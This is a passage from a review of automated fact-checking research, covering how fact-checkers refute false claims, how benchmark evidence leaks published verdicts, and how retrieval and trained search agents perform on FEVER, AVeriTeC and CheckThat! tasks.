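2. The report refutes the claim only if both are about the same protest, since there could have been two.
3. The two texts agree that there was a protest in the Netherlands but disagree about its purpose. Going by content alone, they appear to describe different events.
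4. The system could match them if it knew that the claim had got the purpose wrong. But then it would already know that the claim was false, which is what it wanted the report to show.

Glockner and colleagues see two ways to refute such a claim. One is to establish the link through something other than the claim's content. For instance, if the post included a video of the march and a broadcaster had used the same video in its report on gas extraction, the match would show which protest the post was about. The other is to find global counter-evidence, such as a reliable record showing that nobody in the country had protested against COVID-19 measures at the time.

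They also say that content cannot show that two accounts describe the same protest. That is right for a claim this short, but a longer one might give the date, the town and the size of the crowd. If all three matched the report, most readers would accept that it was the same protest, though they couldn't be certain.

Entity disambiguation doesn't solve the problem. In the protest claim, a system can correctly identify Holland, the protesters and the COVID-19 measures and still be unable to determine which march the claimant meant. The spying claim has no unclear names, but the system lacks the claimant's reason for making it, and the claim doesn't mention any legislation.

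### How fact-checkers refuted 75 false claims

To find out how often fact-checkers depend on the source guarantee, Glockner and colleagues read the full fact-checking articles on 100 false claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, two American fact-checking organisations. Half of the claims dated from before 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 that a text-based system couldn't be expected to handle, such as a photograph said to show a newly hatched dragon. For each of the other 75, they recorded the main way in which the fact-checkers had refuted it:

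| Main strategy | Needs the source guarantee? | Before 2019 | 2020–21 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local counter-evidence | Yes | 19 | 16 | 35 | 46.7% |
| Showing that the source isn't credible | Yes | 9 | 5 | 14 | 18.7% |
| Global counter-evidence | No | 10 | 10 | 20 | 26.7% |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | No | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.3% |

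The source guarantee was necessary for 49 of the 75 claims, or 65.3%. Global counter-evidence, the only kind that a FEVER-style system looks for, was enough for 20. The paper reports this group as both 20% and 26% of the claims because 20 is 20% of the original 100 claims and 26.7% of the 75. The second figure is the better measure of what such systems could achieve, since they aren't expected to check photographs.

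Even those 20 claims aren't all easy to refute. A transcript of one interview is enough to refute the claim that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was never asked about the coronavirus. But to refute the claim that illegal immigration "wasn't a subject that was on anybody's mind" before Donald Trump announced his run for president, a system would have to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people discussed the subject before and after it.

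It's also hard to tell from a claim which strategy it will need. One claim said that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco were illiterate. That sounds like something official statistics could settle, but the fact-checkers found no comparable statistics. They refuted the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency.

The sample is small, so the 65.3% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the true share for claims like these could be anywhere from 55% to 76%. The share was 72% for the older claims and 58% for the newer ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some claims also fitted more than one strategy. Two of the researchers tested their agreement on only ten applicable claims and chose the same strategy for nine.

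Both organisations work in English and mostly check claims from countries with plentiful public records. They choose claims for their prominence and potential harm, so the sample doesn't represent false claims in general. Fact-checkers may use other strategies where official documents are scarcer or people trust them less.

The study's 26.7% figure also reflects only how the fact-checkers refuted each claim, and they might have been able to refute some of the other claims differently. A journalist who already has the claimant's source has little reason to look for global counter-evidence too.

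### Could a system check the premise instead?

The shark claim could instead be checked without finding out who started it. A system could look up what a vaccine maker would need sharks for, and then check whether any COVID-19 vaccine uses it. Some vaccines contain squalene, an oil from shark livers, to strengthen the immune response. PolitiFact found that none of the nine COVID-19 vaccines then in use contained it. Vaccine ingredients were public, as PolitiFact's *10 types of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation swirling online, fact-checked* had pointed out months earlier.

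Evidence against a premise also counts against the claim if the claim couldn't be true without that premise. Making a vaccine would hardly kill half a million sharks unless something from sharks went into it, so evidence that nothing did counts against the claim, whatever the claimant's reasons were. That makes it global counter-evidence, although Glockner and colleagues use the shark claim to illustrate local counter-evidence. Some of the 49 claims may be refutable in the same way. If so, the study understates what a system could refute from general sources.

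But the answer to the second question depended on the date. In 2020, nobody knew which vaccines would succeed. Shark Allies' *Half a Million Sharks Could Be Killed to Make a Global COVID Vaccine*, a page on the website of an American conservation group, quotes a Vice article that counted 176 candidate vaccines. Of these, 17 used adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response), and according to the group's research, at least five of the adjuvants contained shark squalene. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, also reported that several vaccines in testing contained it. The same two questions would therefore have led to "possibly" in 2020 and "no" by the end of 2021, so the system can't tell which answer it needs if the claim has no date.

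Other claims don't depend on a premise. The government could spy on bank accounts without a tax law that mentions it, so checking the law doesn't settle the claim unless the claimant relied on that law. If a system guesses the wrong premise, it may refute an argument that nobody made. Breaking the Dutch claim into questions doesn't help either, because answering "Was there a protest?" and "What was it about?" still requires knowing which protest the claim refers to.

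Checking a claim's premises lets a system assess more claims without the claimant's source, but mainly claims about physical processes, laws and institutions, because general sources record what would have to be true for such claims to hold. It helps little with claims that misdescribe a particular event or document.

### What is silence worth?

If credible sources would have reported the deaths of half a million sharks, then the fact that none did should count against the claim. How much it counts depends on two probabilities. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before anyone searches, and r the probability that a search would find a credible report of it if it were true. To keep things simple, suppose that credible sources never report a false claim as fact. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

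p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

The starting value p depends on where the claims come from. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected posts on the social network X that users had asked Grok, its AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok judged 51.4% of them true, leaving out those on which it gave no clear verdict. Professional fact-checkers concentrate on claims they expect to be false, and only 11% of PolitiFact's articles end in a verdict of true or mostly true. The values of r below are invented:

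| What the claim is about | r | Still true, if p = 50% | Still true, if p = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major public event | 95% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| The same event, but the search misses 30% of existing reports | 66.5% | 25.1% | 4.0% |
| A minor or local event | 20% | 44.4% | 9.0% |

If a thorough search finds no reports of a major event, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to about 5%, which most people would consider a good reason to reject it. If the search misses 30% of the reports, the probability falls only to 25%. For a minor event, finding no reports hardly changes the probability. The verdict therefore depends on how well the system's retriever works and how much publicity the event would have received if it had happened, and FEVER doesn't test whether a system knows either of these.

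False claims often spread about things that trusted sources would be unlikely to have reported even if they were true. News outlets can't report secret surveillance until someone discovers it, so the lack of coverage is only weak evidence against a claim of spying. Outlets also need time to report, so an hour-old rumour will have no coverage whether or not it is true.

The shark claim is difficult for a different reason, because a search for it would have found coverage. Discovery's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Threatens Shark Populations* (2020) reported that conservationists were warning of half a million deaths. A system could easily take this article as support, since it matches the claim almost word for word. But the article reports a warning, which any number of credible outlets could repeat even if no one had killed a shark. To treat missing evidence as a sign that the claim is false,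 the system would have to detect that none of the articles described the killing itself.

The best argument for treating a lack of coverage as evidence against a claim is that people often do so, and sensibly. Fact-checkers relied mainly on it for five of the 75 claims. FEVER's open-world rule forbids it, but a system outside FEVER could report that it had found no support for a claim that would have made headlines if true. The best objection is that this gives readers a probability but no explanation. Glockner and colleagues point out that effective debunking gives the correct fact and explains the mistake behind the false claim. A lack of coverage provides neither, so it can't show readers that the Dutch protest was about gas.

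### Tracing a claim to its origin

Finding the origin of a claim can provide that explanation. The shark figure is fairly easy to trace because so many articles repeat it. A researcher at Shark Allies told Snopes that he had used the amount of squalene in existing adjuvants to estimate how many sharks it would take to meet demand for COVID-19 vaccines. Discovery ran its story on 28 September 2020. In November, Canadian Geographic's *COVID-19 vaccine might require compounds from shark liver* (2020) repeated the estimate and included the condition that a vaccine with shark squalene was selected. The Facebook post of December 2021 kept "could" but left out the condition. By then nine vaccines were in use, and none contained shark squalene.

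The trail shows that someone had turned a conditional estimate into a warning about vaccines in general. The phrase "half a million sharks" is too distinctive to have arisen twice by chance, so it connects the Facebook post with Shark Allies without the user's testimony. An unusual number or phrase can therefore identify a claim's source from the text alone, but this doesn't work for a claim like "People are protesting in Holland", which has no such distinctive wording.

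Glockner and colleagues describe automated tracing as a promising direction that few researchers had explored. One obstacle is that posts become unavailable. When Wack and Warren went back in August 2026 for the posts that users had asked Grok about at the start of the year, 11.5% had been deleted, made private or removed. Another obstacle is privacy, since a dataset that preserves the original context of claims has to include personal data from social networks.

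A system that finds a claim's origin must also identify what kind of source it is. The media background checks that Nichols and colleagues studied could identify a publisher as satirical. The system would then have to treat that as a reason to reject the claim. In four cases, the language model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested would not reject a claim because it came from a satirical or fabricated news site.

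### Finding the paper behind a post

Researchers have made more progress with one type of source, scientific studies. Social media posts often mention a study without linking to it, as in "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". Since 2025, CheckThat!, an annual competition on fact-checking technology, has included a task to find the paper such a post refers to. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) justify the task in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* with Glockner and colleagues' argument. When no counter-evidence exists, a fact-checker can still assess the quality of the study and check whether the post describes it accurately.

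The 2025 task used 15,699 posts from X and 7,718 papers related to COVID-19. It differs from FEVER in what counts as success. Hafid, Kartal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Scientific Web Discourse* that most retrieval tasks accept any evidence that helps to check a claim, while theirs accepts only the paper most likely to be the basis for it. For example, one post mentions a Monash University study in *Antiviral Research*, in which a single dose of ivermectin stopped the coronavirus growing in cell culture. A system has to return that paper and gets no credit for another ivermectin study, however relevant.

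The score, MRR@5, is the mean reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), with no credit for a paper outside the top five. In 2025, BM25 scored 0.43 and the best of 30 teams scored 0.68.

The 2026 task added German and French posts and enlarged the collection to 10,000 papers. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the system that won against 36 other teams. It works in three stages:

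1. A dense retriever picks 100 papers. German and French posts keep their original wording and also get an English translation, because the papers are in English.
2. A reranker reorders the 100.
3. Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight language model, compares the top ten and moves one to first place.

In development, these stages brought the average score to 0.639, 0.742 and then 0.765, and the complete system scored 0.763 in the official test, so it put the right paper first for between about 53% and 76% of posts. The lower figure assumes that the right paper came second whenever it wasn't first, and the upper figure assumes that it was missing from the top five in those cases. Another entry, described in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (Bhuyan and Deka, 2026), averaged 0.586, so results still vary a good deal between systems.

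The winning design has a drawback for fact-checking because its last stage uses a language model to select the paper that best supports the post. For example, the prompt says that if a post claims increased deaths, the model should check that the paper's results confirm the increase. If the post misrepresents its source, the right paper will fail this test, and the model may select a different paper that happens to agree with the post. The method is therefore circular again in a new way, since it identifies the source partly by assuming that the claim is accurate.

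Removing that assumption would reduce performance only slightly. The reranker's customised prompt also refers to support for the claim, but the system still scored 0.738 in development with the standard prompt and no third stage. The published scores are broken down by language, not by whether the posts were accurate, so they don't show how well any of these systems finds a paper that a post misrepresents.

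The task is also easier than tracing most rumours. Every post mentions a study, if only vaguely, and the study is always in the collection, so a system never has to detect that a claim has no identifiable source.

### When a claim misuses its source

A system that has the source must still find where the claim departs from it. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for this task, built from articles by Health Feedback, an organisation that reviews health claims with the help of scientists. An initial set of 527 articles and 8,695 links yielded 184 false claims that each misrepresent a scientific publication.

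They treat each claim as the conclusion of a bad argument. One example is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Its accurate premise is that a study found that chloroquine reduced infection by a coronavirus. To get from there to the claim, a reader has to accept two further premises, both of which the study undermines:

| What the study says | False premise needed to reach the claim | Fallacy |
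|---|---|---|
| It used no human subjects. | What works in cells works in people. | Composition |
| It tested SARS-CoV-1, an earlier virus. | The two viruses respond alike. | False equivalence |

The accurate premise supports the claim only when combined with the false ones. A system receives the claim, the accurate premise and the relevant fact about the study, and has to write out the missing false premise and name the fallacy. It doesn't need evidence that hydroxychloroquine doesn't work, or to know what the claimant was thinking. Someone who had read only part of the study wouldn't know that it used cells, but their claim would still depend on the same false premise.

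GPT-4, a leading model at the time, named an accepted fallacy as its first choice for 31.7% of the missing steps, compared with 13.1% for random guessing. It got at least one step right for 57.1% of the claims. When the researchers gave it the false premise in words, it chose the right fallacy 77.1% of the time, so identifying the faulty step was harder for it than naming the fallacy. These scores probably understate its usefulness. Human reviewers judged that 67% or 87% of the premises it wrote, depending on the prompt, suitably connected to the claim, although it often named the wrong fallacy for them.

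The test was easier than real fact-checking because the researchers supplied the right publication and summarised its relevant parts from the fact-checkers' articles, so a system didn't have to find the important sentence in a long paper. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) addresses that harder problem. *MisSynth* (2025) uses synthetic data to make systems better at naming fallacies.

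All the claims in the dataset are also false, so a system that labelled every post a misuse of its source would always be right. The results therefore don't show how often a model would find a fallacy in an accurate summary. Scientific findings always involve some generalising, from a sample to a population or from one hospital to others, so a strict reader could object to almost any claim based on a study. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the tested models in practice.

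### Has someone already checked the claim?

A system can avoid much of this work if a fact-checker has already done it. False claims tend to come back in new wording, and Struß and colleagues' outline of the verification process puts the search for earlier fact-checks before the search for other evidence. *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes earlier fact-checks as highly effective evidence in practice, though researchers regard using them as "cheating". Both views are reasonable. An earlier fact-check supplies the source guarantee along with the verdict, because a journalist has already traced the claim. But new claims have no earlier fact-check, so a benchmark that allows this evidence doesn't measure how well a system handles new claims.

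Matching also requires care, because two similar claims may need different verdicts. Glockner and colleagues found two similar claims about President Obama's economic stimulus. One was that he had promised to keep unemployment under 8%, and the other was that he had promised it would fall to 5.7% or 6%. A fact-check of the first is relevant to the second but doesn't settle it.

The date of the evidence matters too. Snopes looked into the shark estimate more than a year before the Facebook post that PolitiFact checked. CIMPLE, an online catalogue of fact-checks, dates the Snopes article to 9 October 2020 and lists its verdict as uncertain, which was fair while vaccines with squalene were still in testing. A system that matched the 2021 post to that article would have found the right claim and source but returned an outdated verdict.

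A system that has both articles could prefer the later one, but it may not be able to tell that they concern the same claim. Fact-checkers publish their verdicts in a standard machine-readable markup, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that this markup doesn't require a shared identifier for each claim. Organisations also use rating scales that don't match. A program therefore has to decide from the wording whether "as many as 550,000 wild sharks" and "half a million sharks" refer to the same claim, and then whether one organisation's "uncertain" conflicts with another's "false".

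## Do benchmarks built from real claims avoid these problems?

Many newer benchmarks replace FEVER's invented claims with claims that journalists have already checked. These claims are realistic, but each comes with a published article explaining what is wrong with it. A benchmark has to keep that article, and everything that repeats it, out of the evidence. Otherwise a system could score well by finding the journalists' verdict and still fail on a claim that nobody has checked.

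Glockner and colleagues therefore set two tests for a dataset's evidence:

- It must be sufficient, so that a person who read it could justify the verdict.
- It must be unleaked, so that it contains no information that existed only after someone had verified the claim.

It is hard to find evidence against real false claims that is both sufficient and unleaked. PolitiFact's article is sufficient to refute the shark claim, but it is leaked evidence. News reports of the original warning aren't leaked, but they don't refute the claim.

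### A survey of 16 datasets

Glockner and colleagues applied the tests to 16 datasets. None of those with real misinformation passed both:

| Datasets | False claims | Evidence | Sufficient? | Unleaked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, COVID-Fact, WikiFactCheck, FM2, FaVIQ and a 2021 dataset by Thorne and colleagues | Generated or reworded | Mostly Wikipedia and scientific papers | Yes | Not applicable |
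| LIAR-PLUS, PolitiHop | Real | Parts of the fact-checking article | Yes | No |
| Climate-FEVER, HealthVer | Real | Wikipedia or scientific papers | No | Yes |
| UKP-Snopes, PubHealth, WatClaimCheck | Real | Sources that the fact-checkers used | No | Yes |
| MultiFC, X-Fact and a 2018 Arabic dataset | Real | Search results | No | No |

The six datasets with generated or reworded false claims avoid the conflict because their creators started from text that already contained the answer. No journalist had checked those false claims, so there was no fact-check to leak.

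Even the fact-checkers' own sources are insufficient. In UKP-Snopes, most of the claims are false, yet the evidence supports them more often than it refutes them. In 45.5% of cases, annotators found that a passage did neither, although the fact-checkers had thought it important enough to include. Fact-checking articles, Glockner and colleagues suggest, link to the claim's original setting and to similar claims, which tend to support it. The articles also link to documents that undermine the claimant's reasoning without contradicting the claim, such as the tax law behind the spying claim. A reader who doesn't know why the journalist included a document can't tell what it proves.

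WatClaimCheck is still useful for training systems that write fact-checking articles, as Struß and colleagues do, but those systems receive the verdict along with the evidence.

### MultiFC

MultiFC is a large dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with Google search results as evidence. Glockner and colleagues looked for leaks in the results for 16,244 false or misleading claims. They searched for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that give away a verdict, and found one or the other for 11,267 claims. (They report this as 69.7%, though the counts work out at 69.4%.)

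Excluding fact-checking sites would not have removed all the leaks. One claim was that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group. A Pinterest page describes the story as fake news.

The researchers also checked two samples by hand. Of 100 claims that their program had flagged, 97 did have leaked evidence. So did 32 of 100 claims that it had not flagged. Combining these rates gives an estimate for the whole set:

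0.694 × 0.97 + 0.306 × 0.32 ≈ 77%

Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had original evidence against any part of the claim. Forty had evidence in their favour, but in 35 cases that evidence was itself misinformation, and in the other five the claim had come true later. A search for evidence on a real false claim was therefore more likely to find support than an independent refutation.

To see whether leaks affected trained systems, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict the fact-checkers' ratings. The scores below are micro-F1, which here equals the percentage of claims given the right rating:

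| What BERT received | PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence | PolitiFact claims without |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and search results | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Search results only | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Removing the claim made almost no difference when the evidence was leaked, so BERT must have been taking the rating from the search results. The researchers confirmed the effect by testing the model on the same claims with leaked and then unleaked evidence. This check was needed because the two columns cover different claims, and those without leaks might have been harder. The gap was smaller on Snopes claims, 68.7 against 57.2, probably because most of them are false and a model can score well by guessing "false".

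### How AVeriTeC deals with the two tests

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, set out to build a dataset of real claims that would pass both tests. It has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Paid annotators worked on each claim in stages:

1. One annotator read the fact-checking article, extracted the claim and added any missing context. For example, "we have 21 million unemployed" doesn't identify the country. The annotator also recorded the speaker, publisher, date and place.
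2. Another annotator turned the fact-checkers' reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. This annotator could follow the article's links or use a Google search limited to documents from before the claim, but could not cite the article itself.
3. Someone who had not seen the article read only the claim, questions and answers, then chose a verdict and wrote a justification.
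4. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the question-writing and the check. If they differed again, the researchers discarded the claim.

Besides supported, refuted and not enough evidence, AVeriTeC has a "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label. It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by omission. AVeriTeC's justifications may also rely on looser inferences than FEVER allows. If a claim is that a vaccination rate was 50% on 1 February and the evidence gives 33% for the day before, an annotator may reason that such a jump is unlikely.

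AVeriTeC passes the sufficiency test fairly well, because the annotator in the third stage had to judge each claim from the evidence alone. When new annotators repeated the work for 100 claims, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503, compared with 0.684 for FEVER. The main figure of 0.619 comes from a version of kappa better suited to uneven labels. Claims were discarded after repeated disagreement, so the dataset probably contains fewer claims that the evidence can't settle than fact-checkers meet in practice.

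It passes the leakage test only approximately. About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. If annotators couldn't find the claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, and other coverage might have appeared by then. Google's estimates of when a page appeared are also sometimes wrong.

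The annotators had learned from the article where to look, and a date limit can't remove that knowledge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims and found useful evidence for nine by searching with the claim and with questions written by a language model. Searches with the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. The evidence was on the web before the fact-check, but for about a third of these claims, finding it required a question informed by the fact-check.

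AVeriTeC doesn't provide the source guarantee that was needed to refute most of the false claims in the earlier study. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a system can recover the claimant's reasons by asking questions, because it is given the claimant's identity. This should work better for a politician's speech than for an anonymous rumour.

### Scoring evidence that could come from anywhere

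FEVER's scorer can check whether a system returned particular sentences from Wikipedia. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different words, so AVeriTeC scores the similarity between a system's questions and answers and the annotators'. It pairs them up in the way that gives the highest total:

evidence score = (1/n) × max Σ f(system's pair, annotators' pair)

Here n is the number of question-and-answer pairs the annotators wrote, and f is METEOR, a measure of similarity between texts. A system may submit up to ten pairs. It gets credit for a correct verdict only if its evidence score is at least 0.25.

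That standard is hard to meet. When two sets of annotators worked on the same claims, their questions and answers scored only 0.22 against each other on average. To compare South Africa's alcohol consumption with that of other countries, one annotator might look up its rank in Africa and another the number of litres per person. Both answers could be useful, but they share few words. The scorer also doesn't check the cited page, so it can't detect an invented answer. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens as supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that doesn't exist.

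The first AVeriTeC system scored 15% by this measure. With the annotators' evidence, its classifier got 49% of verdicts right.

### The contests of 2024 and 2025

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes the FEVER workshop's first contest on these claims, held that year. The organisers provided roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim to spare entrants the cost of web searches. The winner, InFact, works in six stages, from interpreting the claim to justifying the verdict.

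*ClaimCheck* (2025) lists verdict accuracy on the development set, regardless of evidence quality. InFact, which uses GPT-4o, got 72.4% right, and HerO, which uses an openly available Llama model, got 75.2%. GPT-4o without any evidence got 53.2%, less than the 61.0% from always answering "refuted". Evidence therefore mattered much more here than on FEVER, where the same GPT-4o scored almost 89% from the claim alone.

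The 2025 contest emphasised open models and efficiency. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no competing system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

### Claims with pictures

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* reports on the successor contest, which used 1,297 claims that combine text with images. Entrants had to return evidence as well as a verdict. A language model estimated what share of the annotators' evidence each system had found, and a verdict counted only if that share was at least 0.3, so one match was enough for a claim with three pieces of evidence.

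Six teams entered the final phase, and all beat the organisers' system, which scored 11.4%. The winner, HUMANE, scored 54.5%, and the runner-up scored 53.7%. A much simpler system came third with 34.7%. It uses one language model query per claim and one reverse image search per picture (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026, *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*).

Reverse image search finds other pages that show the same picture, and fact-checkers used it for 67% of the test claims. It can also supply the link missing in the Dutch protest example.

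The evidence is again easier to find than it would be in practice, because the organisers used the annotators' questions and answers to help write search queries and added the pages the annotators had cited. They excluded fact-checking sites and limited the search by date. The collection still had gaps because the download program extracted text from only about 64% of the addresses for the test claims. HUMANE downloaded the pages again with better software and gained 24% more text about the claims.

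The rare labels remained a problem. HUMANE scored zero on the 21 or so test claims labelled "not enough evidence", and the best result on them, 19%, came from the organisers' own system. The scoring is also rough. When two people rated how well a system's evidence covered the annotators' evidence, their ratings agreed moderately (a correlation of 0.50). The automatic scores correlated less well with the human ratings (0.31), and for HUMANE's evidence the correlation was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, and raters often thought the pictures unnecessary even where the annotators had included them. Even so, the teams ranked in largely the same order under the human ratings as under the automatic scores.

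Memory of old fact-checks doesn't appear to explain HUMANE's win. HUMANE scored 73% on claims from after January 2025, when its model's training data ended, and 53% on earlier ones, though only 22 claims were that recent.

### Where does a system lose the evidence?

Contest scores don't show whether a system failed to find the evidence or misjudged it. Pavlíček and colleagues separated these two failures by checking the same 293 claims under easy and hard conditions. The claims came from FEVER, the deliberately difficult FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, judged the claims.

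In the easy condition, the system searched small stores of annotated evidence. These held about 50 passages for each of the Wikipedia datasets, while each AVeriTeC claim had its own store with the annotators' questions and answers. In the hard condition, it searched 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, an average of 550,000 passages of archived web text per claim. The table gives results for a single search that combines keywords and embeddings:

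| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Right verdicts, small stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Right verdicts, full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on these AVeriTeC claims, more than the system scored even with the annotators' evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program would get every claim with a different label wrong. With each label given equal weight, the system scored 57.6% and the program would score 25%.

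On FEVER 2.0, as on FEVER, nearly all the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information", whereas on AVeriTeC it came mainly from refuted claims. The system got 42 of the 66 refuted claims right with the small stores and 20 with the full collections. Of the 21 supported claims, the number it got right fell only from 17 to 14.

Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotations cite web pages, only 39 had every cited page in their collection. The system passed text from all the cited pages to the model for just six. Missing pages can't fully explain the drop in correct verdicts, which was proportionally larger for the 39 claims with every page present (from 26 to 13) than for the 60 with at least one missing (from 38 to 23).

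One reason may be that the two AVeriTeC conditions differ in the kind of text they contain as well as in size. The small stores contain answers that annotators wrote after reading the fact-check, and these sometimes state its conclusion. The full collections contain raw web text, so the model has to work out the answer itself. The 29-point drop therefore reflects the loss of the annotators' answers as well as the difficulty of the search.

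With the small stores, most errors came after retrieval. The model had complete evidence for 56 of the 62 wrong verdicts on claims with annotated evidence. Some of these errors came from the system's own safety rules, which lost it six correct verdicts on AVeriTeC. One rule requires an extra check when a claim reports what someone said. A claim about Nigeria, "35% of revenue goes to states", triggered this rule because the program parsed "states" as a verb.

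### Does more searching help?

If one search misses the evidence, further searches might find it. Pavlíček and colleagues tried three ways of continuing, all with the full collections:

| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | About 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| One search, repeat run | About 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Search again if the model finds the evidence insufficient | 2.3 to 2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
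| Plan questions, then follow up on open ones | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent chooses its own searches | 7.7 to 10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

The agent's results on FEVER and FEVER 2.0 are identical to those from running the single search a second time. Its most promising result is a six-point lead on AVeriTeC, but the 95% interval runs from a three-point loss to a 15-point gain. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%. In a different run, designed to reduce random variation, searching again when the evidence seemed insufficient added between one and four points. None of the methods recovered most of the loss.

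The study tested only one small model as a searcher, and a larger one might plan better. The researchers used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected both the scores and the comparisons. Even with identical input and settings meant to remove randomness, the model's verdicts changed on 32 claims between two runs with the full collections. With about 100 claims per dataset, a gain of a few points would be impossible to distinguish from this variation.

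### Models trained to search

Training a model to check facts seems to help more than prompting it to search again. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as Pavlíček's model, to investigate claims on the live web. At each step, the model can run a search, read a page or stop and give a verdict, with a limit of 30 searches and page visits.

The researchers first trained the small model to imitate 4,361 investigations by a larger model. As the larger model worked, GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps and corrected poor ones before they took effect. GPT-5.1 did not know the right verdicts, but the researchers kept only the investigations that ended in the correct verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on claims the small model still got wrong at least some of the time, with a reward for each correct verdict and a small bonus for reaching it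 without unnecessary searches.

These are the results on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Macro-F1 gives the four labels equal weight:

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 48.0% | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.8% | 42.2 |
| OpenFC | 75.4% | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no search | 53.4% | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own search | 77.0% | 48.5 |

Even with search, the untrained small model scored below the 61.0% that always answering "refuted" would get here. Training added almost 18 points. Some of this gain could come from learning patterns specific to AVeriTeC, since the training data included other claims from that dataset. But accuracy also rose by 5 to 27 points on three datasets that weren't used in training.

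OpenFC's results don't contradict those of Pavlíček and colleagues, who gave an untrained model new search procedures. The scores can't be compared directly, because the claims differ and a live search engine may be much better than a search of archived text. Comparisons between papers are generally unreliable. For example, *ClaimCheck* reports 67.0% for its own system on AVeriTeC's development set, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.4% for the same system with a different language model.

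Wang and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so a correct verdict may rest on poor evidence. The rare labels also remain difficult. OpenFC recognised 11% of the claims labelled "not enough evidence", and GPT-5.4 with search recognised 20%.

Another line of work improves how a model reads evidence it already has. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to break a claim into questions and answer them from a supplied document. In training, a question scores highest if removing its answer would change a correct verdict to a wrong one, and loses points if removing its answer would correct a wrong verdict. The model averaged 86.3% on benchmarks related to its training data and 69.8% on others, with the two verdicts given equal weight. That matched models with 32 billion parameters. However, it doesn't search for evidence and can answer only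 "supported" or "refuted", so it can't report that the evidence is missing.

### Does searching the web bring the fact-checks back?

Open search relaxes the assumption that one trusted corpus contains the evidence. The web includes laws, statistics and the satirical articles that start some rumours, so a system can look for the basis of a claim as well as for facts that contradict it. Labels for missing evidence may also no longer hold when the search extends to the web. SciFact labels a claim as lacking information based only on its own collection of abstracts, and Wang and colleagues left those claims out because the web might well contain the answer.

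But the web also contains the fact-checks. Wang and colleagues blocked dozens of fact-checking sites and rejected any page that had no date or was newer than the claim. They describe these filters only for the systems that used their search tools, not for GPT-5.4's own search. Some of the 24 points that GPT-5.4 gained from searching may therefore come from published verdicts. On a set of 160 more recent claims, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled every supported claim and 88% of the refuted ones. Either access to fact-checks or good ordinary evidence would produce such a result, and the paper doesn't include a test to distinguish them.

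A list of blocked sites is a weak filter by itself. In MultiFC, 2,268 of the claims with apparent leaks had search results whose wording gave the verdict away, but none from a recognised fact-checking address. A date limit should catch most such pages if the dates are right. Neither filter can remove what a model learned in training. AVeriTeC's newest claims date from December 2021, so a recent model may have been trained on the fact-checks of all of them.

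With fact-checks filtered out, OpenFC still correctly labelled 89% of AVeriTeC's refuted claims and 75% of its supported ones, so the web often has usable evidence about real claims. However, these are claims that journalists could settle and whose evidence was enough for an annotator to reach the same verdict.
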